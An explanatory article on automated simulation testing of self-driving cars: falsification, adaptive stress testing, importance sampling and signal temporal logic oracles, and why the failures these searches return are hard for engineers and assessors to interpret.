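# Why failures found by automated simulation tests of self-driving cars are hard to interpret, and how they can be made readable

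## Testing a self-driving car in simulation

Before a self-driving car carries passengers, its developers test the software on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulators, which are computer models of streets and traffic. Much of the simulator testing is automated. A search algorithm changes the simulated surroundings, such as how another driver brakes, and repeats the run until the car crashes or breaks a rule. The algorithm can find many failures, but it returns each one as a long sequence of numbers, so somebody must work out what went wrong and whether it matters. Methods that help with this work are part of explainable AI, the study of how to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar et al., 2024) lists "interpretable validation" as one of the field's five contributions to safe driving.

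### Why developers look for rare failures in simulation

The simplest way to show that a car is safe would be to drive it a long way and count the crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distance needed in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the American research organisation RAND. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. Let R be the probability that a car completes one mile without a fatal failure. After m miles without such a failure, a developer can claim that reliability with confidence C = 1 − Rᵐ, which gives m = ln(1 − C) / ln(R). For the human death rate and a confidence of 95 per cent, m is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars would have to drive day and night at 25 miles per hour for about 12.5 years without a death. To measure the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than only show that it is below a limit, the same fleet would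 need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

Waymo has since come close to the smaller distance. It reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. By the company's own analysis, they had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or worse. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so comparing injuries takes far fewer miles than comparing deaths. But Waymo's figures come from cars already in service, and developers have to judge a new car, or a large change to existing software, before they release it. A crash total is also little help in finding what to repair.

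Simulation lets developers create dangerous situations safely and repeat them at will. But Li and Wang (2023), in *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, object to companies that offer simulated miles as evidence of safety, because some miles test the car far more than others. A million miles on an empty motorway, for example, would reveal very little about how the car handles junctions. Testers therefore direct the simulation towards situations in which the car is likely to fail.

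### How a simulated run works

The driving software that engineers test in the simulator is called the *system under test*. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual modular design. A perception module combines data from cameras and laser sensors, a localisation module works out the car's position, a planning module chooses a short path ahead, and a control module turns that path into steering and speed commands.

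Testing this software requires a simulated street, other road users and a way to judge the result. Li and Wang connected an existing industrial simulator to a scenario generator, which chooses the test, and a monitor, which checks the result. At each short time step, the simulator sends every road user information about the free space nearby, along with any instructions from the scenario generator. The road users move briefly and report their movements, and the simulator updates the map. Meanwhile, the monitor checks the sequence of positions and speeds against the properties that the car should have.

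Engineers call such a run *closed-loop* because the car's decisions change what it encounters next. If the car brakes, the driver behind may brake too, and the sensors then pick up a different scene. A replay of recorded sensor data lacks this feedback. The feedback makes the test more realistic but the outcome harder to explain, because the error behind a collision may have occurred many steps earlier. Shaw and colleagues point out that a single run can call each module hundreds or thousands of times, and that every output influences later sensor inputs.

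The monitor acts as the *test oracle*, the rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure. According to slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America, "never crash" is not a sufficient requirement, and testers have to add an "unless". A self-driving car hit from behind while waiting at a red light has crashed, but few people would blame its software. Without the "unless", the oracle counts such crashes as failures, and they fill the results.

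### Disturbances and the failure set

A *disturbance* is one change that the test makes to the surroundings at one time step, such as another driver's acceleration, a pedestrian's change of pace or an error in a sensor reading. The full sequence of disturbances in one run is the *disturbance trajectory*, x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). Each trajectory has a probability p(x), which represents how likely it would be on a real road.

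*Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives a small example. The car under test is about to turn left across the path of one oncoming car. At every step of 0.18 seconds, the test can leave the oncoming driver alone or impose one of six disturbances: a medium or major slowdown, a medium or major speed-up, a switch of the turn signal, or a switch of the driver's intention to turn. Each medium change has probability 0.01 and each of the other four disturbances has probability 0.001, so the probability of no disturbance at a given step is 0.976. The steps are independent, so the probability of a whole run, p(x), is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Over eleven steps, about two seconds, a run without any disturbance has probability 0.976¹¹, or about 0.77. A run with a major speed-up in each of the first two steps and no disturbance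 after that has probability 0.001² × 0.976⁹, or about eight in ten million.

The experimenters assigned these round numbers. Other experimenters fit p(x) to traffic data. When disturbances vary continuously, as a pedestrian's acceleration does, p(x) is a probability density. In every case p(x) is a model, and a failure that is improbable under the model may be common on a street that the model describes badly.

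The *failure set*, E, contains every disturbance trajectory that makes the system under test fail, and x ∈ E means that x is one of them. When the software, the starting situation and the oracle are fixed, the disturbances alone determine whether a run ends in failure. Changing any of the three can change E. For example, a software update may remove one trajectory from E and add another, so a list of failures describes only one version of the car.

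### Three aims of testing

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three things a tester may want to know about E.

The least demanding question is whether the tester can find any member of E. *Falsification* is the search for any x with x ∈ E. The tester cannot try every trajectory. Even the two-second left turn, with seven choices at each of eleven steps, has about two billion, and realistic tests have far more. When failures are rare, most random trials end without one. Search algorithms instead try to minimize a quantity that falls as the car gets closer to failure, such as the smallest distance between the car and any other road user during the run.

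A falsifier may return a collision that requires five other drivers to behave absurdly at once. The second aim is therefore to find the *most probable failure*, the x that maximises p(x) subject to x ∈ E. Adaptive stress testing is designed to do this, usually with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward.

The third aim is to estimate the total probability of failure, which is the sum of p(x) over all x in E, or an integral where the disturbances are continuous. A tester could draw runs at random from p and calculate the share that fail, but if one run in a million fails, a million runs produce one failure on average. *Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs needed by drawing them from another distribution, q(x), under which failures are common. The tester then weights each failure by p(x)/q(x), so a failure that is a thousand times as likely under q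 as under p counts as one thousandth of a failure.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) showed in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* that one algorithm can serve all three aims, but the answers are not interchangeable. One car may have a single fairly probable failure and hardly any others, while another has thousands of improbable failures that together make it more dangerous. Finding each car's most probable failure does not show which car is more dangerous. Comparing their total probabilities of failure does, but an engineer who has only those numbers does not know what to fix. A search that finds no failure does not prove that E is empty, and the Stanford AI Lab's introduction to these methods listed as an open question how sure testers can then be that the system is safe.

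### Black-box testing

Most of these searches treat the system under test as a *black box*. The tester chooses the disturbances and observes what the car does, without using the software's inner workings. Corso and colleagues apply the term to any system whose inner model is unknown or too complex to reason about. White-box methods use a full description of the system. The best-known family of these methods, formal verification, can sometimes prove that no failure exists. Engineers have proved this for small neural networks by analysing their weights, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large. In grey-box testing, the tester knows some of the inner workings.

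Black-box testing also suits companies that want to keep their software private. The Stanford AI Lab describes a search for failures of an aircraft collision avoidance system in which the testers could not observe the simulator's state. They controlled each run only through a seed, the number that starts a random-number generator.

The results of a black-box search are hard to interpret because they consist only of a sequence of disturbances and the failure that followed. An engineer cannot tell from these alone which module, if any, made an error.

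### Signal temporal logic

An oracle must be exact enough for a computer to apply it to every run. Ordinary English is too ambiguous for this, so many testers use *signal temporal logic* (STL), a formal language for statements about values that change over time. *ARCH-COMP 2026* (Khandait, 2026) reports on the falsification category of an annual research competition, in which participants look for inputs that make a system violate requirements written in STL or the closely related metric temporal logic.

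The simplest STL statement compares a value with a number, as in v < 10. The signs ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ¬ (not) join such comparisons, and two further signs add time. The square □ means "always" and the diamond ◇ means "eventually", each within the interval that follows it. If v is the car's speed in metres per second, then

□[1 s, 3 s] (v < 10)

means: "From second 1 to second 3, the speed stays below 10 metres per second." With d as the distance to the destination in feet,

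◇[0 s, 100 s] (d < 10)

means: "At some moment in the next 100 seconds, the car comes within 10 feet of its destination." The first formula fails if the speed reaches 10 even once in the interval. The second holds if the distance drops below 10 even once.

STL also has a measure, *robustness*, of the margin by which a run satisfies or violates a formula. For the first formula, it is the smallest value of 10 − v between seconds 1 and 3. If the car's top speed in that interval is 7, the robustness is 3. If the top speed is 12, the robustness is −2, and a negative value means the run violates the formula. A search algorithm can look for violations by moving towards runs with lower robustness.

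An STL formula used as an oracle describes what the car must do. Corso and Kochenderfer also use STL formulas for the disturbances, so that one short expression describes what the surroundings did in a family of failures.

### What a reader needs from a failure

In one collision from the left-turn example, the oncoming driver signaled a turn but drove straight ahead. The car under test predicts what oncoming traffic will do from turn signals and right-of-way norms, so it began its turn and the cars collided. Anyone who receives such a result has four questions about it.

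The description above explains what happened in the collision in terms of drivers, signals and turns. The disturbance trajectory contains the same event as a sequence of codes or measurements, and few people could recognise it there.

The engineer needs to know which other failures are like this one, because a search that returns 200 collisions may have found anywhere from one weakness to 200. A group of failures that share a pattern or a cause is called a *failure mode*. In this example, the engineer would want to know whether misleading signals also cause collisions at other speeds and distances.

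The *root cause* of a failure is the fault or condition whose removal would have prevented it. The misleading signal is an obvious candidate, but an accurate account of what happened is not enough to identify the root cause. Perhaps the planning module trusts signals too much, or the car had time to stop but braked too late. Rerunning the test with one thing changed can distinguish between these two explanations.

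Whether a failure matters depends on how probable it is, how much harm it does, and whether it is a *valid failure*, one that the system under test could reasonably have been expected to avoid. This collision is arguably valid, because human drivers sometimes forget to turn off their signals, and a careful driver waits to see whether the other car really turns.

A method can answer one of these four questions well without addressing the rest, and the people who read the results don't need all four answers equally. Shaw and colleagues divide an engineer's work on the software into three tasks: locating the fault, explaining how it led to the failure, and repairing it. The third question matters most for this work, and the engineer can start on it with a single failure. The engineer can also check the answer, because the original test should pass after a correct repair. The second question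 then matters too, because a repair that fits one test too closely can leave related failures in place or create new ones.

A *safety assessor*, who may work inside or outside the company, judges whether the evidence shows that the car is safe enough. Kuznietsov and colleagues write that developers need transparency to debug a system, while regulators need it to audit and certify the system. The assessor needs to know whether the known failures are rare and valid, how many distinct modes they form, and what the search may have missed, but seldom needs to know which module to rewrite. ISO 21448, one of the industry's safety standards, requires a numerical acceptance criterion or validation target for each hazard. An assessor from outside the company may be unable to change the software and rerun the test, and so depends on the developer's account of the cause. The assessor then needs some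 evidence that the account is correct as well as readable.

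## Why found failures are hard to read: the mathematics

A search algorithm returns the trajectory that scores best under its objective, the quantity it tries to maximize or minimize. In falsification, the score depends on whether the car fails and how close it comes to failing. In adaptive stress testing, it also depends on how probable the disturbances are. Much of the difficulty in reading a result comes from these objectives and from the number of disturbances in a run.

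### Adaptive stress testing as a decision process

Falsification accepts any failure, however improbable, whereas adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable one. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, state the problem as follows:

maximise p(x) = p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ), subject to x ∈ E.

Here sₜ is the state of the simulation at step t, which includes the position and speed of every road user, and p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the disturbance xₜ in that state.

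Adaptive stress testing treats the problem as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of repeated choice in which the next state depends only on the present state and the present action. The test program controls the surroundings. At each step it observes the state and chooses a disturbance, the simulator advances, and the program receives a number called the reward. Over many runs, a reinforcement learning algorithm looks for the choices that give the highest total. Without optional extras, the reward has three cases:

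- If the car has failed, the reward is 0 and the run ends.
- If the run reaches its time limit without a failure, the reward is −α, where α is a large number.
- At every other step, the reward is log p(xₜ | sₜ).

The 0 for a failure comes from Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*. It makes the total for a failing run easy to work out:

log p(x₁ | s₁) + log p(x₂ | s₂) + … + log p(xₙ | sₙ) + 0 = log p(x),

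because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A larger probability always has a larger logarithm, so the failing run with the highest total is also the most probable one. Lee and colleagues add a fixed bonus for a failure instead of 0, which raises the total of every failing run equally and leaves their order unchanged.

In the left-turn example from the previous section, a run with a major speed-up in each of the first two steps and no disturbance in the next nine has the total 2 ln 0.001 + 9 ln 0.976 ≈ −14.03. This is the natural logarithm of the probability calculated earlier, about eight in ten million.

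The method works only if α is large enough. The least probable run of eleven steps has a disturbance of probability 0.001 at every step, which gives a total log probability of about −76. With α above 76, every run that ends in a crash scores better than every run that does not. Late rewards must also count as much as early ones. Reinforcement learning often multiplies later rewards by a discount factor, and Lee and colleagues set this factor to 1 so that the sum stays equal to log p(x). Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) brought the method from aircraft to cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, where they trained a neural network with a factor of 0.99. With that factor, the hundredth step counts for only 37 per cent as much as the first, so late disturbances reduce the total reward less than they should.

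Even with the right reward, the search can settle on a failure that is more probable than similar failures but less probable than a very different one. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer acknowledge this weakness and add that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene.

### How many numbers a failure contains

Corso and Kochenderfer tested a car that follows a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. They used three starting situations for the left turn. In the first, the car under test is 15 metres from the centre of the junction and travels at 9 metres per second, while the oncoming car is 29 metres away and travels at 10 metres per second. If nothing unusual happens, the car under test finishes its turn before the oncoming car arrives. In the other two situations, the oncoming car travels at 20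 or 29 metres per second, and the car under test normally waits. The collision caused by a misleading turn signal, described in the previous section, started with the oncoming car travelling at 20 metres per second.

In the first situation, the crash happened because the oncoming driver made a major speed-up in each of the first two steps, adding 3 metres per second squared to the normal acceleration. Together, the two speed-ups lasted 0.36 seconds and put the oncoming car roughly two metres further along by the time of the collision, just far enough to reach the turning car. The cars collided after eleven steps, at 1.98 seconds, which gives the two billion (7¹¹) possible sequences mentioned earlier.

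The second scenario is a crosswalk. The car approaches from 35 metres away at 11.7 metres per second, while a pedestrian 4 metres from the centre of the lane walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second. The car should stop and let the pedestrian cross. At each step of 0.2 seconds, the test sets six numbers:

- the pedestrian's acceleration along the road and across it;
- the error in the pedestrian's sensed position in the same two directions;
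- the error in the pedestrian's sensed velocity in the same two directions.

In one version the collision came at 3.0 seconds, after 15 steps, so the disturbance trajectory contains 15 × 6 = 90 numbers. These numbers vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible trajectories. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2⁹⁰ trajectories, or about 10²⁷.

A test run can involve many numbers even when the scene is small and lasts only a few seconds. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) tested a car at a junction with one other vehicle. They used four sensor errors at each of 23 steps, or 92 numbers per run. The 2019 crosswalk study by Koren, Alsaif and colleagues included a version with two pedestrians, each with six numbers per step. Its tree search allowed up to 100 steps, so the longest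 run had 1,200 numbers.

An engineer cannot identify the important numbers by their size. If the pedestrian at the crosswalk accelerates at 1 metre per second squared during only the first of the 15 steps, they end the run 58 centimetres from where they would otherwise have been. The same acceleration in only the last step moves them 2 centimetres. A sensor error, by contrast, has the most effect while the car is deciding whether to brake. The car's reaction to one disturbance also changes the effect of the next.

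Some results contain no physical quantities. When Lee and colleagues use a simulator that hides its state and can be controlled only through seeds, the search returns a list of seeds. Two seeds that differ by one can produce unrelated disturbances, so nobody can tell from the list what happened without replaying the run and recording it.

### How irrelevant disturbances enter

The two early speed-ups are nearly enough to cause the left-turn crash. When Corso and Kochenderfer fixed the disturbances at those two steps and drew the rest from p, 96.8 per cent of the runs ended in a collision. Any other disturbance in such a run is probably irrelevant to the crash, but most search methods would add some.

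For comparison, Corso and Kochenderfer used importance sampling with a uniform distribution, which gives each of the seven options the same chance at every step. Six of the seven options are disturbances, so a run of eleven steps contains an average of 11 × 6/7, or about 9.4, disturbances. Under p, the average is 11 × 0.024, or about 0.26. One uniform run in 49 begins with two major speed-ups, and the nine steps that follow contain about 7.7 more disturbances on average. The record of such a crash shows a driver who speeds up, slows down and switches the turn signal on and off within two seconds, with nothing to distinguish the two speed-ups that caused the collision from the other disturbances.

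Importance sampling weights correct for the extra disturbances when a tester estimates the total failure probability, but the individual runs are still poor examples for an engineer to study.

Falsification has the same problem for a different reason. Its objective does not include p(x), so removing an irrelevant disturbance does not improve the score. When disturbances vary continuously, random sampling makes almost every value non-zero. A crosswalk failure found this way has 90 non-zero entries, even if only a few of them affected the car.

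A search that accounts for probability can still leave irrelevant disturbances in the failure it finds if it stops short of the best answer. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues compared two search algorithms in their crosswalk simulation. Monte Carlo tree search records the choices it has tried as a tree and explores the promising branches further. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. With one pedestrian starting 2 metres from the lane's centre, tree search found a collision with a total reward of −131, and the neural network found one with −62.

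Much of the difference came from small sensor errors spread through the tree search's run. When the experimenters recalculated its reward with those errors set to zero, the total rose to −71. The tree search could not remove the errors separately because it chose one seed per step, and that seed determined both the pedestrian's movement and the sensor errors. The experimenters do not report a new simulation, so the recalculation alone does not prove that the car would still have hit the pedestrian without the errors.

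### Maximising probability with discrete disturbances

If the search does find the most probable failure, discrete disturbances such as those in the left turn leave no room for irrelevant ones. Suppose that a failing run x contains a disturbance at step t, and that the car would still fail without it. Let x′ be the same run with "no disturbance" at that step. The other steps are unchanged and independent, so

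p(x′) / p(x) = 0.976 / p(xₜ).

For a medium disturbance the ratio is 0.976 / 0.01 = 97.6, and for a major one it is 976. The run x′ also fails and is far more probable, so x cannot be the most probable failure. The same argument applies to any group of disturbances that the tester could remove together. Every disturbance in the most probable failure is therefore necessary to that particular crash.

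The proof depends on "no disturbance" being the most probable option at every step, and it doesn't guarantee the shortest list of disturbances. Over three steps, three medium disturbances have a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. Two major disturbances and one undisturbed step have a slightly lower probability, 0.001² × 0.976. If both sequences caused a crash, adaptive stress testing would return the one with three disturbances.

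### Maximising probability with Gaussian noise

Sensor errors usually follow a different model. In Corso and Kochenderfer's crosswalk scenario, each error is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero. Small errors are common, and the density is highest at zero.

Consider one kind of error, zₜ, measured in standard deviations, over n steps. Suppose that the car fails when the errors add up to a total S, as might happen if the software averages its sensor readings over time. The density of the whole sequence is proportional to

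exp(−(z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ²) / 2),

so the most probable way to reach S is the one with the smallest sum of squares. Write each error as the average plus a deviation, zₜ = S/n + eₜ. The deviations must add up to zero, which gives

z₁² + … + zₙ² = S²/n + e₁² + … + eₙ².

The sum is smallest when every deviation is zero. The most probable failure therefore divides the total equally among all the steps.

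A single jump of size S has the sum of squares S², while the even spread has S²/n. The even spread is more probable by the factor

exp((S²/2) × (1 − 1/n)).

For a total of 3 standard deviations over 15 steps, this is exp(4.5 × 14/15) = exp(4.2), or about 67. For a total of 6, it is about 20 million.

An engineer could see at once that the single jump is a large sensor error at step 8. In the even spread, the error at every step is a fifth of a standard deviation, which looks like the ordinary noise of a working sensor. Every one of these errors is needed, because the total would fall short without it. Maximising probability has removed the unnecessary errors, but the resulting sequence is still hard to read.

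Real software rarely gives every reading the same importance. If the car fails when the weighted total w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ reaches S, then by the same reasoning each error is proportional to its reading's weight. Only readings with no influence get an error of zero. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, used the log p reward with Gaussian position errors to test the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. They found that the main patterns in the errors were strongest just before the collision, as one would expect if the last readings had the most influence. They still considered the raw noise of little use for explaining why the truck had failed.

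Corso and Kochenderfer modeled the pedestrian's acceleration as correlated over time rather than independent at each step. Accelerations 0.2 seconds apart have a correlation of about 0.88, so a sudden jump in one step is improbable under the model. The most probable failures therefore contain smooth changes that last for several steps, such as a pedestrian gradually walking faster. These can be easier to describe than scattered noise.

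Small changes in the reward can reverse the result. In 2019, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues replaced log p with −log(1 + M) as the reward at each step. M is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a disturbance lies from its average. For a single error, it is the size of the error in standard deviations. The crosswalk example in the 2020 formulation uses M itself as the penalty. The table applies each reward to a total error of 3 standard deviations over 15 steps.

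| Reward at each step | Total for one jump | Total for an even spread | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| log p, without its constant | −4.5 | −0.3 | Even spread |
| −M | −3.0 | −3.0 | Equal |
| −log(1 + M) | −1.39 | −2.73 | One jump |

Only the first reward finds the most probable failure. The third gives a shorter list of disturbances, but the failure it finds may be much less probable than the tester believes. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues chose the distance as a stand-in for probability, and they do not present it as a way to make failures readable.

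Wang and colleagues aim to draw many failures at random, in proportion to their probability. Each failure drawn this way is harder to read than the even spread. If the 15 errors must total 3 standard deviations, each error averages 0.2 but still varies by about 0.97 from run to run, so the noise is almost five times the size of the pattern that causes the failure. Averaging 100 such failures would reduce the noise to about 0.1 and make the pattern visible, which is one reason to study failures in groups.

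### What a single failure leaves unknown

A failing trajectory is one point in a 90-dimensional space. It shows that E contains this point, but not how far one can move from it before the car stops failing.

Two cars can have the same most probable failure but very different failure rates. Suppose car A fails whenever the 15 sensor errors total at least 3 standard deviations, and car B fails only when every error lies between 0.20 and 0.21 standard deviations. The most probable failure for both cars is an error of 0.20 at every step, so a perfect adaptive stress test gives the same result for both. But the total of 15 independent errors has a standard deviation of √15, or about 3.87, so car A fails in about 22 per cent of runs. Car B fails in fewer than one run in 10³⁶.

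Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer point out that no individual failure can have a higher probability than the most probable one. This gives only a very loose limit on the total probability of failure. If the most probable failure in the left turn had a probability of eight in ten million, multiplying this by the two billion possible sequences would give a limit of about 1,600, which is useless because a probability can never exceed 1.

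An engineer can explore the region around a failure by changing the numbers and running the test again. Raising and lowering each of the 90 numbers once takes 180 runs. Testing every combination of raised and lowered values for each pair of numbers takes 16,020, and larger combinations soon become impossible to cover. Corso and colleagues describe a measure called dispersion, the radius of the largest ball in trajectory space that contains no tested point. A tester could use it to see how large a gap remains, but they note that it is difficult to compute in many dimensions.

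The failure set may also be *multimodal*, meaning that it consists of separate regions with safe trajectories between them. A car might fail when a driver signals misleadingly and also, for unrelated reasons, when a driver brakes hard twice. If the first failure needs one disturbance of probability 0.001 and the second needs two such disturbances, the first is about a thousand times as probable. A successful search for the most probable failure returns only the first. Lee and colleagues state that once their search has found a failure, the remainder is devoted entirely to raising the probability. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) and *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) both identify this convergence on a single failure as the main drawback of falsification methods.

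Moss and colleagues instead estimate how probability is distributed over the whole of E, but this can take a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues ran ordinary random simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks to obtain a reference for their junction. In the rarest of their four scenarios, 707 million runs produced 1,028 crashes, each of which was again a list of 92 numbers.

### The missing term for readability

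Neither falsification nor adaptive stress testing scores a trajectory by how easily a person could describe it. In the left turn, three medium slowdowns in a row have the same probability as three at steps 1, 5 and 9, and if both sequences cause a crash, they receive the same reward. An engineer could summarise the first as "the driver braked for half a second" but would have to list the separate slowdowns in the second.

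A tester could add such a term. Corso and colleagues mention searches with extra penalties, for example to make the other drivers obey traffic laws, and a penalty λ for every disturbed step would work in the same way. Suppose that the total error of 3 standard deviations is divided equally among k steps. The search then minimises 4.5/k + λk. With λ = 0 the minimum is at all 15 steps, and once λ is above 2.25 it is at a single jump. The single jump is shorter to describe but 67 times less probable than the 15-step failure, and probability theory does not determine the right value of λ.

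Counting disturbances is also a crude way to measure readability. A failure may involve only one disturbance, such as a large error in the pedestrian's sensed sideways velocity at step 9, but an engineer still has to work out why that error made the car fail. Corso and Kochenderfer's algorithm searches for signal temporal logic (STL) formulas instead of individual trajectories.

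## What search experiments return

### Collisions at a crosswalk

In the crosswalk tests described above, Koren and colleagues compared tree search with a neural network from three starting situations. The car under test aims for 25 miles per hour on a road with no other traffic. In the first two, one pedestrian starts 2 or 4 metres from the centre of the car's lane. In the third, two pedestrians start on opposite sides of the lane's centre, 2 and 5 metres from it. Both algorithms found a collision every time.

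| Start | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: total reward | Neural network: simulator steps | Neural network: total reward | Who was at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 | Pedestrian |
| One pedestrian, 4 m | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 | Car |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 | Pedestrian |

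The researchers plotted the pedestrians' paths. From 2 metres, both algorithms made the pedestrian walk towards the car. In the tree search's version, the pedestrian almost stopped and then turned hard left into the car. An engineer learns nothing from such a collision about how to improve the car.

Starting from 4 metres, the pedestrian crosses almost normally and the car hits them, because it ignores anyone who has not yet stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues suggest extending its detection beyond the kerb. This collision needed by far the smallest disturbances, as you would expect if the car has a real weakness. But the researchers had built the car's driving model and already knew that it ignored people at the roadside. Someone testing unfamiliar software would have to infer this from the paths.

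With two pedestrians, the tree search returned a failure in which the pedestrian the car does not hit suddenly accelerates towards the far side of the road. This acceleration again resulted from using a single seed per step, which here controlled both pedestrians. A reader could easily mistake it for part of the cause of the collision.

The difference in the number of steps the algorithms need is less clear than it appears in the table. Koren and colleagues write that the neural network needed less than 1 per cent of the tree search's steps, but in the second situation it needed 43 per cent. They also multiplied the tree search's average by 100 to represent the repeated runs needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search took about 18,500 steps to find its first collision in the second situation, far fewer than the network took to finish training.

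The result of a search depends on both the starting situation and the algorithm. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) varied five starting values at the same crosswalk: the pedestrian's speed and two position coordinates, and the car's speed and position. It divided each range in half, which gave 32 regions, and searched from the centre of each. Tree search found a collision from 21 centres, and a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, found one from 30. Tree search therefore missed an existing collision from at least nine centres.

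A second recurrent network, trained on the whole range, found collisions in all 32 regions when it could start anywhere within them. The most probable collision it found did not start from any of the 32 centres. Dividing each range into three would have required 243 separate searches and might still have missed this collision.

### Unavoidable and repeated crashes

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) tested two cars driving one behind the other towards a crosswalk, with a pedestrian on each side. A failure occurred when the leading car came within half a metre of the other car or a pedestrian. The study used a tree search to find 25 failures. In all 25, the leading car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to the car. The car could not have avoided any of these failures, and they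 were so alike that an engineer would have learned little from reading more than one.

The researchers tried two changes to the reward. The first uses *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a set of driving rules that defines a safe distance and a proper response when the distance becomes too small. For two road users moving in the same direction, the safe distance is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B),

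or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the one behind and the one in front, and ρ is the response time. The one behind may accelerate by up to a during the response time and must then brake by at least b, while B is the hardest braking possible for the one in front. A similar formula covers sideways distance. When a situation is unsafe in both directions, a car that does not brake as the rules require is behaving improperly.

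The chosen parameter values affect who is blamed. Corso, Du and colleagues set the response time to zero because their simulated car reacted without delay. With their braking value of 0.7 g, a car travelling at 11.1 metres per second must stay 9 metres behind a stationary object. A response time of one second would raise this distance to 22 metres, so some cars judged to have behaved properly with zero response time would be judged at fault.

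Under the new reward, a collision counts as a failure only if the car behaved improperly for more than a chosen share of the run. This changes the test oracle, so fewer collisions count as failures. In the printed formula, the reward for a run without such a collision falls as the share of improper behavior rises. This is the opposite of the stated aim, so the formula probably contains a sign error.

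The researchers tested this change with one car and one pedestrian. They trained a neural network with each reward and drew 1,000 disturbance sequences from each network. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. For example, a pedestrian walked into its side as it passed. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for over a quarter of the run.

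In their example, the car fails to stop for a pedestrian directly ahead. They consider the car clearly to blame, but they also attribute the failure to sensor noise. The rules establish that the car should have braked, but not whether the engineer should improve the braking decision or the sensors.

The second change rewards the search for finding failures that differ from those it has already found. To compare two paths, the program divides each into the same number of segments, finds the average position in each segment, and measures the distance between matching positions. Two paths that run side by side 2 metres apart have a dissimilarity of 2. The reward for a crash is now proportional to its average dissimilarity from the best failures found so far, so an unusual crash can rank above a more probable one.

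With this reward, the tree search again returned 25 failures. In four, the leading car braked too little and came too close to a pedestrian. In six, the second car followed the first too closely. These ten may point to weaknesses in the driving software, but a pedestrian was still at fault in the other 15. Corso, Du and colleagues left combining their two rewards for later work.

### Searching for moments that people consider dangerous

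Responsibility rules need exact formulas, and adaptive stress testing needs a probability for every disturbance. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) replaced the probability with human judgement. Their simulated car had learned to drive on a three-lane motorway among 40 other vehicles. At every step, the test program chose one of five manoeuvres for each of the eight nearest vehicles, which gives 390,625 combinations. The drivers also react to one another, so a realistic probability for each combination would be hard to specify.

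People labelled individual moments from simulated runs as dangerous or safe, and a neural network learned to predict the labels. The reward at each step was

(1 − σ²) × βμ + σ² × h,

where μ is the network's average estimate that the moment is dangerous, σ² is its uncertainty, β is a scaling constant, and h is a simpler measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead. The less certain the network is, the more the simpler measure counts.

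Du and Driggs-Campbell then used the responsibility rules to judge the failures. In one of two starting configurations, the car behaved improperly for a median of 32 per cent of the run, compared with 21 per cent when the search used the simpler measure alone. This comparison is better evidence than their other one, in which people labelled the failures, because the search had learned to produce moments that people would label dangerous. They do not say how many people labelled the failures or what made those people experts.

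A failure with more bad driving is more likely to be valid, but it may be harder to diagnose. One example contains both tailgating and lane changes that force other drivers to brake. An engineer would have several faults to investigate without knowing which one led to the crash. The search also no longer estimates how likely the other eight drivers are to behave as they did, so an assessor cannot tell whether the failure is rare.

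### Sampling from the failure distribution

Instead of changing which failure scores best, a tester can draw many failures, each with a chance proportional to its probability. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, did this for a left turn with the same seven options as the earlier example. Let v(s) be the probability that a run now in state s will end in failure. If disturbance x leads from s to s′, their program chooses it with probability

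p(x | s) × v(s′) / v(s).

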